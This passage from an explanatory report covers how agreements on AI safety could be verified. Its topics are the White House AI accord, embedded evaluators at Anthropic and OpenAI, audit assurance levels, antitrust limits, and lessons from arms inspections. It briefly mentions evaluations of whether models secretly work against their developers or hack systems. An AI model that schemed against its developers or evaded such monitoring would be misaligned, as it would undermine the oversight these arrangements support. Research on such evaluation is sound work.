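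Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A country with weak intelligence services might rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But outsiders can't easily verify secret evidence, and an agency may refuse to reveal how it got the evidence, so a government could be certain of a violation and still fail to convince the other parties.

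## How are agreements between AI companies checked?

Companies rely mostly on auditors to check their promises about AI safety, since they have no satellites or intelligence agencies to watch their rivals. A company usually chooses its own auditor. The most prominent agreement of this kind is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026.

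### What the White House Accord promises

The executives who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign.

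The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main commitments. Each company promises four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
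- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet to set standards. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

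The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. A company with a weak filter for questions about biological weapons could pass its audit if the filter worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

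The auditor reports to the company's own board. None of the four layers requires anyone to send the results to the government, the public or the other signatories. Each company would therefore learn little about whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which verification is supposed to establish.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. The accord itself therefore adds nothing to F, the penalty in the compliance condition. A company that broke its promises could still lose customers or staff, but only if somebody found out.

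### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. The White House then published a statement. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes it, and *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the passage on technical controls.

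| Date | Commitment | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whether the company has named an auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls on models | Whether the roadmap exists, but not whether the controls work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | Very little, unless the company publishes them |
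| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company discloses this |

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) calls these firm deadlines, but the companies only "will aim" to hold the board meeting by then, and the statement as quoted includes no consequence for missing a date. The dates are still an improvement, because before December a company without an auditor could say it was still looking for one, whereas from January it will have missed a deadline.

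Hiring an auditor is also much easier than making sure the auditor is good. A company that can choose its auditor has a reason to prefer a cheap and lenient firm, so the market may reward bad auditors. A technology auditor makes this case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) and argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to protect careful firms from competitors that undercut them.

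Such rules could come from the task force. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days to finish, until mid-February 2027, which is after both of the companies' deadlines. So the companies will probably choose their auditors before the government has any advice on what an auditor should do.

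### What embedded evaluators can see

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. The evaluator can follow a model through training and talk to the people building it, whereas an auditor who visits for a few weeks depends heavily on what the company decides to show.

Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would match it. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. But two people familiar with the negotiations said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic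 replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish.

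OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and concludes that they are useful but fall well short of Altman's pledge.

| Evaluator | What it can examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, with six staff who have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
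| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, with a team of six for four months | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) | One run only, with a broader assessment still under negotiation |
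| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire, the fourth organisation at OpenAI, will analyse the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, so its role is closer to consultancy than to verification.

The difference between the two companies matters most for detecting broken promises. According to thezvi, none of the four OpenAI projects checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The evaluators also have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom the evaluators can talk to. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would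 know that information was missing.

METR's access at Anthropic is much better suited to finding a broken promise, because Anthropic can't veto findings about its practices or incidents. How well the arrangement works will be clearer once METR publishes a finding that Anthropic would have preferred to keep private.

METR's work with both companies also suggests how rivals might check a mutual deal without opening their files to each other. An organization like METR could examine both companies and tell each only whether the other had complied. But METR would need similar access at both, and at OpenAI it can so far examine only one training run. The companies have also discussed barring individual evaluators from working at two labs at once. METR could assign a separate team to each company, but it would then have to compare the teams' findings without passing secrets between the teams.

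### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it. Its first embedded evaluator, announced in September, was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one audit contract, but it could lose other business with Anthropic if it wrote a harsh report. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the labs they assess.

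Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. This would remove the financial conflict of interest, but the nonprofits would have to find donors, and the company could still end their access.

Yoshino and Lemos (2026) propose a stricter standard in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its content decisions, so they have an interest in its reputation. They argue that overseers need secure funding, control over their own membership, standards that the company can't change whenever they become inconvenient, and the power to make decisions that bind the company. METR can publish criticism of Anthropic but can't order it to do anything.

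Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whichever side is right, the firings may make other employees hesitate to help evaluators. METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce the risk to employees who talk.

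### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Before the accord, seven companies had also made voluntary promises at the White House, in July 2023, which the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* called "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models and to protect model weights from theft.

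In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had made those commitments. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and gave credit for what a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

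A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found a violation. A company might protect its weights well and say nothing about it, since details could help thieves. But then the promise did little for outsiders, who couldn't tell which companies were protecting their weights.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to explain which risks the company would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model approached them. Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 of the 20 with published policies in 2025. The other eight had published none, even though this promise was unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether a framework is public. The count also doesn't show whether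 the 12 followed their policies.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a broader scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on their safety practices, and none did better than a C+. The grades reflect what the panel thinks companies should do, so a company could keep all its promises and still get a poor grade.

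These results come from before any company had embedded evaluators. They give some reason to expect companies to comply partially with the accord, and to comply better where outsiders can see the result.

### Anthropic's conditional promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that unconditional pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

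The change makes sense if the AI race is a stag hunt, because a company that pauses alone gives up revenue and influence, while the danger may remain almost as great.

But the new promise is harder to check. A Verifier still has to compare Anthropic's safeguards with its models, as it did under the old promise, but now it also has to know how far ahead Anthropic is. That depends on rivals' unreleased models, and Anthropic makes the judgement itself. If every developer adopted such a condition, it would bind at most one of them at a time, because only one could have a significant lead. In a close race, none would have to pause.

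A promise to pause if the main rivals also pause would avoid this problem, but each company would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. That is much harder than confirming that they have hired auditors.

### How much assurance an audit can give

Two companies can both claim an independent audit even if one auditor only read a report and the other spent months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to make such claims comparable. An AAL-1 audit examines particular systems within a limited time and resembles the better outside evaluations that companies already allow. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company and rely less on what it tells them. An AAL-4 audit is continuous and should remain reliable even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor, which would make it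 strong enough for an international treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They do not consider the top two levels feasible yet, partly because an auditor who suspects deception needs to authenticate the model and the records, and the tools for that are unfinished.

Transluce's six-week project at OpenAI looks like an AAL-1 audit of one subject. METR's continuing access at Anthropic probably goes further, though METR can't see the model architecture and would struggle to prove that Anthropic had shown it everything else. Neither comes close to AAL-4. Audits that assume basic honesty can still catch carelessness, which may be the more common problem, and let honest companies show that they are careful. They provide little assurance about a company that has decided to cheat.

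### Audits required by law

Illinois will require audits by law from 2028, at least a year after the accord's deadline for hiring an auditor. A legal duty has some advantages even if the auditor does the same work. A company can't drop it by revising a policy, the way Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. A state can also apply it to companies other than the six that signed the accord.

California and New York laws mainly require developers to disclose more. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed going further than both states by requiring each developer to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and ensure they had funding and enough access. The accord that Anthropic signed three months later also calls for an outside evaluator,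 but it doesn't require a published review or address evaluators' qualifications, funding or access.

A legally required audit could reveal less than METR's voluntary one if the company still chooses and pays the auditor and no rule sets how much the auditor must see. The strongest arrangement would legally require audits with access like METR's, so that the company couldn't abandon them.

### When competition law limits joint restraint

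AI companies may break the law if they agree with each other to slow down, even though each is free to do so on its own. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its benefits. If three AI companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat the delay as a limit on output, because customers would have to wait longer for better products.

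Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended an agreement with rivals by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making a similar claim.

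Joint safety standards are much less risky. Courts generally weigh their benefits against their harm to competition, so the accord's meetings on standards and best practices are probably lawful if the companies stick to that subject. But in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. (Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel.) AI companies could make the same mistake if they agreed that none of them would exceed the "minimum internal standards" due in January.

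A joint pause would carry the least antitrust risk if a law required it, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt a specified kind of safety agreement from antitrust law. The president's signature on a voluntary accord would not make a pause mandatory or exempt it. Without new legislation, companies can ask the US Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but a favourable answer states only what the department currently intends to do, and private parties could still sue. European law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring benefits that consumers share, go no further than necessary and leave enough competition, so a short pause tied to a specific danger would be more likely to qualify than an open-ended one.

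Verification can make collusion easier, because rivals that exchange training schedules and release dates to prove compliance also give each other the information they would need to run a cartel. An independent evaluator could instead collect the data and report only whether each company had complied, which would also protect trade secrets.

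## What does the record of arms inspections show?

Outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies for only a few months, while states have inspected one another's weapons and factories for decades. The four main arrangements for arms inspection differ most in who the inspectors are.

| Arrangement | Main promise | Who checks | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Keep nuclear material in peaceful use | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | More than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 |
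| US–Russian missile treaties | Destroy or limit certain missiles and warheads | The two states check each other | Up to 18 a year under New START, the last such treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Have no chemical weapons | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | About 240 industrial sites a year before the pandemic |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Have no biological weapons | Nobody | None |

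### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Under it, every member except five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. Facilities measure their stock and report it, and inspectors take their own measurements. The basic calculation resembles a shop's stocktaking:

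material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result is rarely exactly zero, because nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

To decide how much missing nuclear material matters, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components, and sets a goal for how quickly it should detect a diversion.

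| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In an AI agreement, the compute threshold would correspond to the significant quantity, and breakout time would correspond to the conversion time. The nuclear figures leave little margin, because a state with plutonium metal and everything else ready could finish the weapon's components before the one-month detection goal had passed, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

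The quantities may also be too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut them by a factor of about eight for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The plutonium figure would then be 1 kg, and inspectors would have to detect much smaller losses.

The IAEA's list of ways to hide a diversion of nuclear material has parallels in data centres. A state can replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, much as smugglers allegedly used replica servers. It can also borrow material from another facility until the inspectors leave. A chip owner could do the same with servers, unless inspectors visited both sites at once or recorded serial numbers.

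### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted regular inspections throughout the 1980s while secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb. Some of that work took place at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA visited routinely. The inspectors went to the places where Iraq kept its declared material and found it there. They discovered the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections.

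The failure showed why inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. Baker and colleagues started from this IAEA distinction when they listed what an AI Verifier must establish.

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. States that accept it also report their uranium mines, nuclear research and production of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that reveal past nuclear work. They used this extra access for only 183 of 3,011 field verifications in 2018, or 6%, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

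The wider access lets the IAEA reach a stronger finding, the "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, including any it might not have declared. For 2025, the agency reached this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the protocol, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). Even with good access, inspectors can take years to become confident that nothing is hidden.

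Inspectors have detected some covert nuclear work themselves, but in other cases outsiders found it first. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. An exiled opposition group publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence services uncovered much of Libya's programme before Libya gave it up in 2003. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. The IAEA reported only in September 2026 that Syria had been building a reactor configured to produce material for possible use in weapons, according to KSL's *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says*. The new Syrian government had helped the agency settle the question.

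This is a poor record of finding hidden sites, but it is weaker evidence about how well accounting works at declared ones. Most of these states built secret facilities and diverted little of their declared material, probably because they expected inspectors to notice if it went missing. Accounting seems to have made diverting declared material a less attractive route to a bomb, but it left other routes open.

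### When a state keeps inspectors out

Inspections also depend on continued access, which the IAEA lost at Iran's key nuclear facilities after Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025. The agency stopped all field work in the country when war broke out again in February 2026 and later resumed visits only to the Bushehr power plant. Before the first attacks, it had calculated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

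The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that July that it aims to detect any diversion of such material within a month. By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to check the stock for about 17 months. The agency said it could not rule out a diversion, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This doesn't prove that Iran diverted anything.

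Even if inspectors return, they can't continue where they left off. In a June statement, the IAEA's director general said the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material (IAEA, 2026). An AI register would have the same problem after a long break in inspections. Inspectors could count the chips again, but they might never learn what the chips had computed in the meantime.

### Missiles, warheads and counting rules

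The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, inspected the initial stocks and watched each other destroy a total of 2,692 missiles by 1991. Short-notice inspections continued for another decade.

A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation. Under a limit, inspectors who see one missile must still work out how many others exist. Even so, in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the treaty ended in 2019. Inspections had ended 13 years before the accusation, so the case is better evidence about a ban without inspections than about inspections.

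The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START) limited long-range weapons. It assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so neither side had to look inside every missile. Its last successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). It counted the actual warheads on missiles but counted each bomber as carrying one, even though a bomber could carry many. The bomber rule was inaccurate but easy to check, and negotiators of an AI agreement might also prefer rules of this kind.

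Each year under New START, the two sides exchanged full data twice and could each make up to 18 inspections, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. Ten of the 18 could take place at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Covers hid the warheads' design but let inspectors count them.

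Ten random checks a year would have a 65% chance of finding at least one missile with extra warheads if 10% of the missiles carried them, but only a 10% chance if 1% did. Both governments could accept such a small sample because a few extra warheads would hardly matter between arsenals of 1,550. An AI agreement could rely on so few checks only if minor cheating were equally harmless, and a computing cluster too small for satellites to find may not be harmless.

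### The end of New START

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START when they suspended inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to respect the main limits but stopped sharing the required data, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty also prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence tools that a state uses without the other's cooperation. The United States still had these when the inspections stopped.

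Satellites can only partly replace inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes American compliance reports that ruled out large-scale Russian activity above the limits. But the 2024 report said that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during part of the year. The United States couldn't be sure without inspectors to check the warheads directly.

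In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Trump said he wanted an improved treaty instead, and his administration insisted that future arms control include China. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking, but the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits in February.

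The United States and Russia can each still choose to stay below 1,550 warheads, but neither has to let the other check. Inspections ended once relations collapsed, even though the two countries had the most experienced inspectors of any arms control partners.

### The chemical inspection that no state has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is in some ways a closer model for AI agreements. Many chemical plants can switch from making a medicine or pesticide to making something much more dangerous. The convention therefore defines a chemical weapon partly by its intended purpose, and a state can keep many toxic chemicals in amounts suited to peaceful uses.

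OPCW inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a job that ended in 2023. Their other main task is inspecting industrial sites. Before the pandemic, they visited about 240 of nearly 5,000 eligible sites each year, or about 5%, and went to the riskier ones more often.

If a state suspects a violation, it can request a challenge inspection, a visit to any site in another member state on as little as 12 hours' notice. The suspected state can't refuse, but it can protect secrets unrelated to the convention. Three quarters of the OPCW's executive council can block a request they consider abusive.

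No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet the OPCW later used other kinds of investigation to attribute several further chemical attacks to the Syrian air force. Governments may worry that a challenge inspection will find nothing and seem to clear the suspect, or that the suspect will retaliate by requesting one itself.

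The right to request an inspection adds little deterrence if nobody uses it. If a violator expects a 5% chance of a request and a 60% chance that inspectors would then find the evidence, it expects a 3% chance of being caught this way. New START avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections, so an inspection didn't amount to an accusation. An AI agreement could do the same with random visits and include a separate right to investigate suspicions.

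### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union, which helped draft the convention, expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

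Other countries did notice signs of the programme. Anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the next year, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw suspicious equipment, but their hosts denied that there was a weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

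Outsiders therefore had a clue after about four years and good evidence after about 14. Inspectors could have investigated Sverdlovsk properly, but they might still have struggled to identify weapons work, because the equipment for making vaccines can also make weapons, and a laboratory can destroy a stock of bacteria and regrow it from a tiny sample. States negotiated for years over a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It thought inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets and still miss violations.

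*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) compares several of these agreements and concludes that AI agreements will need robust ways to detect violations. The Soviet case supports that conclusion. But Iraq built a secret programme despite regular inspections, so what inspectors are allowed to see matters at least as much as whether inspections take place.

### Which nuclear tools could work for AI?

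Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one, whereas proposals for an "IAEA for AI" often treat the agency as a single model to accept or reject. For each tool, she asks how technically difficult an AI version would be, whether states would have to cooperate, who would want it and how soon it could start. Three examples show how much her answers vary.

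| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Database of model releases, patents, chip shipments and leaks | High | Needs no consent from states or companies |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish incidents, compute use and test results | Medium | Depends on companies' willingness |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential inventory of a data centre's chips and other hardware | Low | Needs an authority that can demand it |

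Monitors of AI agreements could copy the design of the IAEA's database almost unchanged. It collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, tags them by country and facility, and uses AI to predict their relevance. Analysts then correct the entries, which takes each analyst between five minutes and an hour a day. An independent group could build a version for monitoring AI without waiting for a treaty.

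Voluntary reporting needs more adaptation for AI. States use it to tell the IAEA things they are not legally required to report, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish reports on new models, but they choose what to include, and no agency exists to check the reports against other information.

Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, but a tool that is easy to introduce may find little. A public database, for example, would probably miss a company that kept its project secret. The hardware inventory gets the lowest rating of the three, yet most proposals for AI agreements include something like it. Its main obstacle is that no institution exists to run it, but governments could create one.

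Many of the IAEA's other tools measure nuclear material, and these are the hardest to adapt to AI. Radiation detectors have no use in a data centre, and chips leave no particles that would show an inspector what they computed in the past. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, but may need to be about as capable as an AI system's developers to judge what it can do.

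The agency's most useful method may be comparing what states report with what inspectors observe and what other sources suggest. A violator then has to keep all three accounts consistent, whereas an AI database alone would provide only one of them.

### Are AI chips like uranium?

The comparison works best for chips, which are in one respect easier to check than nuclear material: each has a serial number, so an inspector can count 10,000 of them exactly. Only a few plants make the most advanced chips.

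The number of large data centres also looks manageable. In 2025, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days per facility, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. The highest estimate of the number of data centres above 10 MW is 1,325, so an inspectorate of similar size could visit them all, but it could not give the same attention to the thousands of smaller ones.

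Chips have many harmless uses, and their use can change in seconds. A reactor operator who wants plutonium has to move and process spent fuel, which takes time and specialised equipment. A data centre operator can switch chips from answering users to training a model with a few commands, and counting the chips would not reveal the change.

The switch takes seconds, but a Verifier has some time because training takes longer. A monthly inspection might come just in time to catch a 10²⁵ FLOP training run on 10,000 H100-equivalents, which takes about 29 days, but could come much too late to catch the same run on 100,000, which takes about three days. Large sites would need continuous monitoring.

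The comparison fails for model weights. If someone steals 8 kg of plutonium, the owner has 8 kg less, so the IAEA's calculation can reveal the theft. Weights, like bacteria, can be copied while the owner keeps the original, and stocktaking would not reveal the copying. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage imagines inspectors who make sure that nobody carries weights out on a thumb drive. They would have to catch the copying as it happened, because they couldn't count the copies afterwards.

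The significant quantity is also more stable than a compute threshold. Experts dispute whether 8 kg of plutonium is the right figure, but the physics of plutonium doesn't change. A compute threshold becomes less effective over time because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing.

Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't enforce its findings alone. An equivalent agency for AI could likewise tell the United States and China what it found but couldn't make either comply.

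### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty change behaviour?

Nine states have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them during the 1970s. The treaty may deserve some of the credit, but his forecast doesn't show what would have happened without it.

Comparing members with non-members is also misleading, because states that don't want nuclear weapons are more willing to promise not to build them. Suppose that 80 of 100 states don't want nuclear weapons, and all 80 join the treaty. Of the 20 that are interested, ten join and ten stay out, and half of each group start a weapons programme. Five of the 90 members (6%) then have a programme, compared with five of the ten non-members (50%). The treaty would look very effective even though it had not changed any state's behaviour.

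*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start weapons programmes, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation in the international system overall. The first result could be partly because states that join are already less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) compared members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members, adjusting for each state's willingness to make such commitments, which they estimated from its record of joining other treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence that the treaty changed behaviour than an unadjusted comparison, but willingness to sign treaties is an imperfect guide to whether a government secretly wants a bomb. The result also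 can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the treaty's other benefits and pressures, such as access to civilian nuclear technology and the threat of sanctions.

Researchers who study AI agreements will face the same difficulty. The companies that volunteer for close inspection may already have planned to behave well, so their good record would be weak evidence of what inspection achieved. Researchers would learn more by following companies that accepted inspectors only because a law required it.

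## How do other international regimes punish violations?

An inspector can report a violation, but somebody else has to punish it. States have created procedures for imposing penalties in trade, finance, environmental policy and nuclear diplomacy. Some of these are much easier for a powerful violator to escape than others.

| Regime | Who decides | Who bears the cost of punishing | How long it takes | Can a powerful violator block it? |
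|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization | All members, after a ruling by trade judges | Buyers in the country that retaliates | About four years in the case below | Yes, while appeals are deadlocked |
| Montreal Protocol | All parties, on a committee's advice | Exporters that lose a customer, and rich states that fund aid | Six years in the case below | Not in the committee, but the parties usually decide by consensus |
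| Financial Action Task Force | Its members, by consensus | Banks and their customers | Usually a year's warning before listing | Yes, if it has enough allies |
| UN sanctions on Iran | Any state in the nuclear deal | States and firms that trade with Iran | 30 days after a formal notice | No, but it can refuse to apply the sanctions |
| Kyoto Protocol | A committee of ten | Mainly the violator | After a five-year period ends | It can leave |

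### Trade retaliation

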